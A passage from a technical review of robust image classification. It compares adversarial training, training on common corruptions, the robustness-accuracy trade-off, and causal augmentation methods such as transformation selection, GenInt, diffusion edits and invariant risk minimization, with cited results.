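Fathi and colleagues attribute the reliance on background to the scoring rule, which sums the prediction error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Deep CAMA could in principle use the variable M to account for an odd background and classify the object separately. A classifier that models only p(x | y) has no such variable, so it has to treat the background as evidence about the label.

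## Image classifiers trained on worst-case and on ordinary perturbations

Most research on robust image recognition keeps the ordinary discriminative network and changes its training images. Some researchers use adversarial training, which adds tiny alterations computed to cause errors. Others add noise, blur, occlusion and other flaws common in everyday photographs. Adversarial training became the standard defence against deliberate attacks, but researchers have disagreed about whether it also protects against fog or a noisy sensor, and whether it has to reduce accuracy on clean images.

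### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss L small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its label, δ a change to its pixels, S the set of changes an attacker may make, and E the average over images. S often allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, each of an image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person barely notices.

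For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for a perturbation that raises the loss. It calculates how the loss responds to a small change in every pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. The training step then updates the weights using the altered image and its original label. Because this update changes the model's weaknesses, the next batch needs a new search. Ten search steps per image make training about ten times slower.

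No search can try every change, so a network might look robust only because the search was poor. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times from random points around single images and found that the loss always ended at similar values, without outliers. They conjectured that other attacks based on the same gradients would not find changes that raised the loss much further. Their best networks classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Those figures are now out of date, as are most of the absolute scores below, which come from networks built between 2017 and 2022. The comparisons between training methods are more likely to still hold.

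A low value of this objective guarantees robustness only to changes inside S, and only if the search was good. Even a closely related attack can undo much of the protection. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained one network against a single-step attack and another against a many-step attack of the same size. The first kept 62% of its clean accuracy under the single-step attack but only 27% under the many-step one. The second kept 47% under the single-step attack and 42% under the many-step one.

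### An intervention that depends on the label

Here, the manipulation variable M in the causal model is the change δ to the image, which is zero for a clean image. In this sense, Zhang and colleagues count an adversarial example as an intervention on M.

It is an odd one, though, because the attacker computes

m = argmax_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y),

so the value of M depends on the image, its label and the weights of the network under attack. The change itself can therefore carry information about the label, and the distribution of M moves with every training step.

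Some methods fall between such an attack and a randomised intervention. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a second network to produce noise that confuses the classifier as much as possible. This generator turns random numbers into noise without access to the image or its label, so M depends on the model but not on Y. That makes the noise closer to an ordinary intervention than a standard attack is. The learned noise is still more damaging than Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve). An ordinary ImageNet classifier failed on the typical image at a noise size of 16 for the learned noise, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

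### Adversarially trained networks in fog and noise

The usual test of robustness to ordinary perturbations is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Rusak and colleagues tested published adversarially trained networks on it. A standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly after ordinary training and 29.1% after adversarial training. For a larger network, accuracy was 45.0% after ordinary training and 35.0% after adversarial training. Fog and low contrast did the most harm.

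Laugros and colleagues found that adversarial training had no effect, on average, on robustness to ordinary perturbations. They divided each network's accuracy on perturbed animal photographs by its accuracy on clean ones, and averaged this ratio over ten perturbations. The ordinary network scored 0.85 and four adversarially trained ones scored 0.84 or 0.85. The researchers concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to ordinary ones are independent, but adversarial training had large effects in opposite directions on individual perturbations. It raised the ratio from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96 for Gaussian noise, and from 0.78 to at least 0.91 for blur. It lowered the ratio from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78 for loss of contrast, and from 0.89 to 0.83 or less for shifted images.

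A possible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to disregard faint pixel patterns. That should help when noise adds such patterns or blur removes them. In fog or low contrast, however, the object itself becomes a faint pattern, so the network may disregard it too.

Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, made perturbations comparable by adjusting the strength of each one, including adversarial changes, until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten points. On photographs of 200 bird species and on a collection with 230 fine-grained classes, adversarial training nearly doubled the accuracy lost to elastic distortion and occlusion, and nearly tripled the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise and a wave-like distortion. But it helped against some of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and all of them on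 STL-10, two datasets with ten broad classes each.

The most favourable evidence comes from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021). Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed that earlier studies had used published networks without adjusting the radius ε, which sets the size of the allowed change. Varying ε changed whether adversarial training helped. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave about 74.5% accuracy, while adversarial training gave 73.8% at the usual radius of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255.

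The table combines their results with those of Rusak and colleagues, which fill the two rows for the full ImageNet. ImageNet-100 is a subset with a hundred classes. The last column is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean images, as Laugros and colleagues calculated it.

| Images and training | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 52% |
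| ImageNet, adversarial (published network) | 60.5% | 29.1% | 48% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 55% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial (tuned radius) | 86.5% | 47.7% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (tuned radius) | 93.3% | 82.7% | 89% |

Much of the disagreement disappears when accuracy on corrupted images is expressed as a share of accuracy on clean ones. The published ImageNet network lost ten points on corrupted images, but it also lost almost fifteen on clean ones, and the share it kept fell only slightly. Kireev and colleagues explain the effect of the radius similarly, saying that a large radius lowers clean accuracy so much that corrupted accuracy falls with it.

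The radius doesn't explain everything, because the gain on ImageNet-100 was tiny even after tuning. Limiting the total length of the change, instead of the change to each pixel, raised accuracy on corrupted images to only 48.4%. So far, the large benefit has appeared only on small images with broad classes. Telling bird species apart may depend on the fine detail that adversarial training suppresses. This would fit the results of Gulshad and Smeulders, although they did not test it.

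The results also depend on which corruptions are tested. Laugros and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise and blur but no rotation, shift or occlusion, so its average gives more weight to the changes that adversarial training handles well. Even in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, fog and low contrast remained harder for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one.

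### Training on ordinary damage

The obvious alternative is to train on the distortions themselves, but an early test was discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people distorted photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and clock. They collected 82,880 human responses across twelve kinds of distortion and gave the same task to three well-known networks. People and networks handled changes of colour about equally well. People did better on all the other distortions, often by a wide margin, and one network labelled almost every image "bottle" under strong noise.

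New networks trained from scratch on distorted images each beat the human observers on the distortion in their training set, so the architecture was capable of the task. But the training barely helped with other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. People hardly notice the difference, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

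Training on a wider variety of images did not make networks robust to unseen noise either. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight types of image, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks did well on all eight types but scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out of training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

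Laugros and colleagues later obtained nearly the opposite result. Their network trained on salt-and-pepper noise kept 99% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. Training on Gaussian noise raised the share of clean accuracy kept under salt-and-pepper noise from 79% to 98%. Training on one kind of blur also protected against other kinds.

Transfer most likely failed in 2018 because the noise was far more severe, an explanation Rusak and colleagues also give. An ordinary network kept about four fifths of its accuracy under the noise in the later study, but was close to guessing in the 2018 experiments. Different kinds of mild noise may require much the same adjustment, while recognising an object under severe noise may depend on the exact statistics of that noise. However, *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (2023) found that training on Gaussian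 noise, or on speckle noise, did not protect enough against salt-and-pepper noise.

Robustness transfers less well to very different kinds of perturbation. When Laugros and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of their ten perturbations and tested them on the tenth, the ratio improved only slightly, for example from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gaussian noise.

Rusak and colleagues found more transfer after carefully tuning the strength of the noise. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. Accuracy on the 12 corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. A single well-chosen noise level worked better than a range of weaker ones, which raised accuracy on the same 12 corruptions to 45.2%.

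Their learned worst-case noise raised accuracy only slightly further, to 47.7%. When they instead drew noise at random from the distributions the generator had already produced, without adapting it to the current classifier, accuracy was 47.3%. Nearly all of the benefit on other corruptions was therefore achievable without continuing to optimise the noise.

The clean half of each batch matters a great deal. When Kireev and colleagues instead trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every image, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher on images with either more noise or less. This happens because noise spread over an image's 3,072 values nearly always has a total length close to 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. Training on noisy images alone therefore constrains the network's behaviour only on a thin shell around each image, not inside it. Adversarial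 training covers the inside of a ball, though a much smaller one, with a radius of 0.1 in these experiments.

Training with Gaussian noise on every image gave 80.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10. Adding noise to only half of the images gave 85.0%, better than the 83.4% from the best simple adversarial training. This comparison favors noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to half of the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 83.8%.

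Noise may not be the best ordinary perturbation to train on. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared six kinds on five datasets. Training on elastic distortion (which bends the image slightly), occlusion by a large dot or wave-like distortion transferred best to other perturbations, and training on Gaussian noise transferred worst. In the 2021 study, Gulshad and Smeulders combined elastic distortion, occlusion, noise and changes of colour saturation in training on CIFAR-10. Blur and waves, which were not used in this training, had each originally lowered accuracy by about ten points. After the combined training, blur lowered it by 3.6 points and waves by 5.1, while clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

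Both studies report that training on ordinary damage also protects against adversarial changes. Laugros and colleagues found no such protection against a single-step attack, under which their network trained on all ten perturbations kept 2% of its accuracy, the same as the standard network. The attacks differed greatly in strength, since Gulshad and colleagues had set theirs to lower accuracy by only ten points. The result also depends on whether the attacker recomputes the changes for the retrained network. In the experiments of Laugros and colleagues, the standard network kept 68% of its accuracy when the attacker had computed the changes on a different network, but 2% when the attacker had used the network itself. Rusak and colleagues found that noise training modestly raised accuracy under a very weak attack, from 18.1% to 28.1%, compared with 58.5% after adversarial training.

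Invariance-based training, which penalizes a classifier for giving different outputs on different versions of an image, adds a further gain. Kireev and colleagues tested it with AugMix, which applies several chains of ordinary edits to a photograph and mixes the results. AugMix with labels alone reached 86.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 52.3% on corrupted ImageNet-100, and adding the penalty raised these figures to 88.6% and 59.3%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 95.0% for CIFAR-10 and rose from 86.7% to 88.4% for ImageNet-100, so the penalty does not always reduce clean accuracy, although it did when Wang and colleagues removed texture. Adding a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's internal layers brought corrupted accuracy to 89.6% and 61.1%. Worst-case changes helped more when added to ordinary edits than when used instead of them.

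### The price in clean accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and an allowed change can push another 30 across the boundary, the robust error is 40%. The TRADES training method lets the designer decide how much natural error to accept for a smaller boundary error.

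The split doesn't show that one error must rise when the other falls, but in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where it must. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random value whose average is shifted very slightly towards the correct label.

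Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a lean of 0.03. Any one of them is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The lean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average points to the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can change the lean to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly moves and is still right 95% of the time.

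A classifier that combines the strong and weak features still has to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an untouched input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it classifies the attacked input correctly only if it misclassifies the untouched one. Such untouched inputs make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of the data, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of them and correctly classifies at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs. Those attacked inputs are 95% of the attacked data, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% both accuracies can be 95%.

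More data would not remove this limit, which applies even to a classifier with perfect knowledge of the task. It is still unclear whether classifying photographs resembles this task. People recognise objects accurately and ignore tiny pixel changes, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs. If so, networks may lose clean accuracy only because they have too few examples to find it. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) describes earlier work that supports this view. In that work, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that fitting adversarial examples can raise clean error in small samples, even when the changes never alter the true label and every label is correct. One proposed remedy is to add a large set of unlabelled images to the training data.

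Tsipras and colleagues have two replies. First, people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Second, in their own experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few MNIST training images, as data augmentation often does, but became less accurate than ordinary training as more images were added. This result counts against the simplest version of the small-data explanation, though the gap might close again with far more images than standard datasets contain.

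In practice, the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation radius. The published ImageNet network in the table lost almost 15 points, while the CIFAR-10 network with the smaller, tuned radius lost less than two. Training on ordinary perturbations often doesn't reduce clean accuracy at all. In the study by Gulshad and Smeulders, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on five of six datasets, whereas training on the best ordinary perturbation raised it from 93.2% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.6% to 91.8% on STL-10.

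### Lower robust accuracy from too little data

Adversarial training can make networks less accurate than ordinary training does, even under the attack it is meant to defend against. Clarysse and colleagues found this when there were few training images and the attacks removed information about the object, such as a small black mask, motion blur on a bird, or a shadow over it.

They proved this for linear classifiers. One feature carries the signal, at +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining features are pure noise. The attacker may move the signal towards the wrong class by ε_test, and training guards against a shift of ε_train. With d features, fewer training examples n than features, and noise of standard deviation 1, their theorem implies roughly

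robust error ≈ Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / √(d/n) ),

where Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −z. Take r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test attack of 4.5. After ordinary training, ε_train is 0 and the formula gives Φ(−2.0), an error of about 2%. After training against the same attack, ε_train is 4.5 and the formula gives Φ(−0.5), an error of about 31%.

The inner search causes the harm by moving every training example towards the boundary, which shrinks the signal from 6 to 1.5. With only 50 examples and 1,000 features, accidental patterns in the noise also separate the two classes in the training set, and the classifier shifts weight to them. Its predictions then change less often when the attacker moves the signal, but this gain is smaller than the increase in errors it makes without an attack.

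The same pattern appeared with photographs. Clarysse and colleagues trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and attacked it with motion blur on the bird. Adversarial training raised the error under attack with 20 training images and lowered it with 50. When the attack changed the lighting on the bird instead, adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images. When the attack placed small black masks on CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training again hurt with few training images and helped with many.

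On small subsets of CIFAR-10, checking more mask positions for each training image raised the error under attack, because a more thorough inner search finds masks that cover more of the object. This result runs against the usual advice to make the inner search as thorough as possible. The advice is based on the tendency of networks trained on weak attacks to fail under strong ones.

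## Image transformations and generated images that break a misleading correlation

Fog, blur and noise are equally likely in pictures of cows and camels, but a desert is more likely in a picture of a camel. The landscape helps a classifier predict the animal because a hidden common cause, such as the country, influences both. Ilse and colleagues extend this causal graph by adding the domain, which is the setting or style of the image. The hidden cause influences both the domain and the label. The domain then determines landscape features such as colour and texture, while the label determines the animal's features. Editing the landscape features in a photograph can break their link to the label.

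### When an edit can replace an intervention

Ilse and colleagues' requirement that an edit give the same result as changing the scene first has a name, intervention-augmentation equivariance. For many everyday transformations, it follows in two steps. Let f be the process that produces the image from h_M, the features that depend on the domain, and h_Y, the features that depend on the label. Let g be a transformation such as a rotation. Rotating the picture has the same effect as rotating everything in it:

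g · f(h_M, h_Y) = f(g · h_M, g · h_Y).

If rotation also leaves the label's features unchanged, then g · h_Y = h_Y, and the right-hand side becomes f(g · h_M, h_Y), which is an intervention on h_M alone. The same reasoning applies to changing the hue, which moves every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, and to swapping the red, green and blue channels. Whether the assumption about h_Y holds depends on the task. It fails for handwritten digits under a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9.

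Random transformations weaken the link between domain and label by spreading out the domain's features. Suppose cow pictures are mostly green and camel pictures mostly yellow. Shifting each picture's hue by a random angle from the full circle makes every hue equally likely for both animals, so hue no longer predicts the label. A smaller random shift only weakens the link, because the two groups remain partly distinct. Setting every picture to one fixed hue would also work, but it requires measuring each picture's original hue, which a random shift does not. Each edited picture is a counterfactual version of its original, and many random edits approximate the population that a real intervention would have produced.

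An experiment with artificial data shows how complete the edit has to be. Ilse and colleagues generated five features that depended on the domain and five that depended on the label, with a hidden cause linking the two groups in training but not in testing. They then added strong random noise to some of the features and fitted a linear regression. With noise on all five domain features, test error matched that of a regression that used only the label features. Adding noise to the label features raised the error. But as long as at least three of the five domain features were noisy, the error stayed below that of ordinary training, even when label features were noisy too.

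With real images nobody knows which transformations reach the domain's features, so Ilse and colleagues select them by a test:

1. Divide the images from all training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. Take one transformation from a list and apply it at random to the training images. Train a network to predict the domain, and record its accuracy on the validation images. Repeat this for every transformation on the list.
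3. Select the transformation with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

The list contained ten candidate transformations: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips. The test measures only how much information about the domain a transformation destroys. Turning every image black would therefore score best, so someone still has to choose sensible candidates.

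### Selected transformations on digits and drawings

Ilse and colleagues tried the method on three image collections, training on some domains and testing on another. The table shows average accuracy on the domains left out of training.

| Images | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Selected transformations | All transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
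| Coloured MNIST | 17.1% | 68.7% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

In rotated MNIST, the domains are digits turned by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, and the test selected rotation. The best rival used an invariance-based method that trains the classifier's internal features so that a second network cannot identify the domain from them. Most of the improvement came at the ends of the range. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 96.1% on upright digits, but only from 93.4% to 95.9% on digits turned by 30 degrees, which lie between two training angles. The random rotations covered the full circle, so rotation by the held-out angle was a seen manipulation even though the domain was new.

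Coloured MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), has a stronger misleading cue. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. Training with random changes of hue and position reached 72.1% and 74.1%. Test accuracy was therefore close to the limit for shape, but accuracy on the training domains fell by about 15 points.

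Colour and digit shape agree in 65% of the images in the first training domain and 70% in the second, so even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. This weak signal may be why the selection test also chose translation, although position is unrelated to the misleading cue.

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses. The test selected changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. These changes raised accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%, probably because a classifier that relies on colour can't use it to recognise black sketches on white paper. Other methods did better on cartoons (71.7% for the best of them, against 68.5%) and photographs (91.1% against 88.4%).

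Training with every transformation at once did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, probably because some combinations destroyed the features that identify the object. On PACS, random rotation alone hurt performance. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, but dogs in pictures are usually upright, and a classifier can use this. Ilse and colleagues conclude that a transformation should both preserve the label and change something that depends on the domain.

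### When the outcome ignores the transformation

A later analysis arrives at a more generous rule. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, consider an input X that influences an outcome Y, with a hidden cause C that affects both:

Y = f(X) + ε(C) + noise.

The aim is to learn f, the effect of X on Y. Ordinary regression estimates f incorrectly because X also carries information about C. Akbar and colleagues call a transformation g outcome-invariant if f gives the same result for an input and its transformed version, f(gx) = f(x). Applying g to X before Y came about would have left Y the same, so the transformed data have exactly the distribution that a real intervention on X would have produced. This intervention is soft, meaning that it changes how X arises without setting X to a fixed value.

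A small example shows what this buys. Let X have two features, and let only the first affect the outcome, so that Y = X₁ + C. The second feature is X₂ = C + noise. All the sources of variation are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but ordinary regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/2, because X₂ helps to predict C. Now add random noise of variance v to X₂ in the training data, which leaves the outcome as it was. The weight becomes

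1 / (2 + v).

It falls to 0.25 with v = 2 and 0.1 with v = 8.

Akbar and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian data and unlimited samples, outcome-invariant augmentation never increases the average squared error in the estimated effect. It reduces the error if and only if the random changes act along features correlated with the hidden influence on the outcome, so adding noise to an uncorrelated feature leaves the error unchanged.

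The guarantee covers the overall error, not each feature's weight. Suppose the hidden cause affects both features, so that X₁ = C + noise as well. Ordinary regression then gives weights of 1.33 for X₁ and 0.33 for X₂. Adding very strong noise to X₂ lowers its weight to 0 but raises the weight of X₁ to 1.5, further from the correct value of 1. The average squared error still falls from 0.67 to 0.50, but manipulating X₁ alone would do more harm than before. No outcome-invariant change can correct the weight of X₁, because changing X₁ changes the outcome, so the method reduces the bias from hidden causes but cannot in general remove it.

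Their worst-case variant borrows from a technique in economics. An instrumental variable changes X at random and affects Y only through X, as a lottery for places on a training course affects earnings only through the course. The random amount G by which a transformation changes an input is similar, except that the outcome ignores it. Standard instrumental regression then has many equally good solutions. Akbar and colleagues choose among them by adding the ordinary loss with a weight α:

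E[(Y − E[h(GX) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(GX))²].

Here h is the model and GX the transformed input. The first term penalises predictions that vary with G on average. In the example with one confounded feature, this penalty has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the added noise by 1 + 1/α. With v = 2 and α = 0.25, the weight on X₂ falls from 0.25 to 1/12, or about 0.08. In their linear model, the method is equivalent to training on the worst transformations up to a size set by α. These transformations don't alter the outcome's real causes, unlike the masks and blurs that made adversarial training backfire in the experiments of Clarysse and colleagues.

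In simulations with 2,048 samples, an intermediate α worked best, although in theory very small values are better with unlimited data. Akbar and colleagues also used recordings from an optical device in which tiny images on a screen affected the voltage of a light sensor. A hidden variable controlled lamps near both the camera and the sensor. Augmentation reduced the error in the estimated effect, and the worst-case variant reduced it further. On coloured MNIST, small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved results substantially, and the best version of the worst-case method had the highest accuracy.

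They advise using outcome-invariant transformations generously, arguing that these should do no worse than ordinary training. But random rotation lowered accuracy on PACS even though a rotated dog keeps its label, which is a reason not to apply the advice too literally. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tests. The theorem is about how well a linear model recovers f when the hidden link is broken, given unlimited data. In PACS, the dogs in the test pictures are still upright, so a classifier that has learned to ignore orientation loses useful information.

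### Changing viewpoint and background with a generator

Rotations and hue shifts can't move a ladle from someone's hand to a table. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduces GenInt, a method that makes larger changes with an image generator. It starts from BigGAN, a network that turns a category and a list of random numbers into a picture. Shifting BigGAN's internal values in certain directions changes the viewpoint, background or other parts of the scene, and each direction has roughly the same effect for every category.

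To make a training image, GenInt picks a category and random numbers, chooses one of the 60 directions along which the generator's internal values vary most, and moves a random distance along it. The direction and distance don't depend on the category, so this move should break the link between the object and its setting. The classifier trains on ordinary ImageNet photographs and generated images, with labels as the only supervision. An optional step transfers the look of the generated images to real photographs.

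Unaltered samples from the generator should not break the link, since the generator was trained on the same photographs and reproduces their correlations. Mao and colleagues therefore compared unaltered samples with altered ones. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a small standard network. ObjectNet is a test set of everyday objects photographed from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. The last column is the average error under the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, on a scale where an older network scores 100 and lower is better.

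| Training images | ImageNet (in distribution) | ObjectNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 68.8% | 20.5% | 87.2 |
| With unaltered generated images | 69.2% | 20.6% | 86.5 |
| With GenInt images | 70.4% | 22.1% | 74.7 |

The unaltered samples made almost no difference, while the altered ones helped on all three tests without reducing in-distribution accuracy. But the improvement was small on ObjectNet, the test that varies viewpoint and background. It was larger on corrupted images, especially for kinds of damage that have little to do with viewpoint or background. Error fell from 85.5 to 59.8 under pixelation, but only from 80.0 to 77.5 under fog. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the greater variety of the images, or from distortions that the generator introduces.

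Another experiment supports the role of variety. Mao and colleagues trained networks on generated images alone and tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Networks trained on the altered images reached 45.1% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for those trained on the best set of unaltered images. Breaking the usual correlations does not by itself explain this gain, because those correlations still hold in the test photographs.

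With ResNet-152, a larger network, GenInt reached 39.4% on ObjectNet, more than nine points above the published result of 30.0%. But training on ImageNet with rotations and changes of colour reached 37.4%, so GenInt improved on these simpler edits by only two points. Adding unaltered generated images to the same edits gave 36.4%, one point less than the edits alone.

Mao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on limits for the effect of an image x on its label y:

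P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

The gap between the limits is 1 − P(x), so interventions that make the real images more probable narrow it. But the probability of any particular photograph is tiny, so the limits stay close to 0 and 1. The comparison with unaltered samples is better evidence for the method than these limits.

### Describing the intervention in words

Text-to-image generators let researchers request an intervention in plain language. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to edit training images according to prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". They trained a ResNet-50 network on the edited images and one domain of a collection, then tested it on the other domains. Office-Home contains household and office objects in four styles, NICO++ contains photographs in settings such as grass, water or dim light, and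 DomainNet has six styles, from photographs to quick drawings. The table gives accuracy on the other domains, averaged over every choice of training domain. The middle column shows the best of ten conventional methods for each collection.

| Images | Ordinary training | Best conventional method | Edits from simple prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.0% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
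| NICO++ | 70.0% | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| DomainNet | 25.3% | 26.5% | 31.9% |

The gains were largest where the domains are artistic styles that a short prompt describes well. NICO++ varies the setting, which makes it the closest to the example of the cow in the desert. Simple prompts raised accuracy there by little more than one point, while prompts that a language model had expanded raised it to 73.7%. The scores cover only the target domains, so they don't show whether accuracy fell on the training domain, as GenInt's ImageNet results do.

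These prompts described the test domains, so the classifier had seen the test manipulations during training. Yuan and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment without generating any images in the style of the test domain. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, but it fell from 62.9% to 57.5% for networks trained on photographs and rose from 73.8% to 80.6% for those trained on sketches. The test styles were now new to the classifier, but Stable Diffusion had already learned them from a vast collection of web images. Its edits towards a cartoon may therefore have brought in features of other styles as well.

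That raises the question of whether the intervention matters or only the additional data. Yuan and colleagues searched the generator's own training images with the same prompts and added the results to the classifier's training set. On Office-Home, this worked better than any form of generation, and on PACS it was nearly as good as the best. But retrieval did worse than most ways of generating images at breaking specific misleading links, in tests of reliance on background, on texture, and on the association between hair colour and gender in portraits. A search finds few pictures of a rare combination, whereas a generator can produce them on request.

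Conventional edits reduced reliance on misleading correlations mainly when they happened to change the misleading feature. PixMix, which mixes photographs with intricate patterns, disturbs texture, but training with it increased reliance on the link between hair colour and gender compared with ordinary training. Prompted edits reduced reliance on the misleading feature in all three tests.

Generating a new image from the prompt alone often worked better than editing an existing one. An edit starts from the original image and can stay too close to the original domain. A new image is a sample from the intervened population, not a counterfactual version of a particular photograph. That is enough for training that uses only labels, but not when a chest X-ray must remain the same patient's or when a penalty compares each altered image with its original.

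### Penalising relationships that change

All these methods require someone to name the misleading feature, or at least have a tool that can change it. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, requires neither. It searches for features whose relationship to the label is the same in several environments, such as countries, hospitals or years. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, which suggests that grass is not what makes an animal a cow.

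In its ideal form, the method seeks a representation of the data on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Since finding it exactly is too difficult, Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss. If R_e(f) is the average loss of model f in environment e, training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · ( dR_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

The number w rescales the model's outputs, making its predictions more or less confident. The derivative is zero when no small rescaling would lower the loss in that environment. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement between environments and less on accuracy.

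In coloured MNIST, a classifier that used only colour would need log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single value fits both, so the penalty is above zero. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a classifier that used only shape would need log-odds of 1.10 in each, and its penalty would be zero. The method can therefore reject colour even though colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

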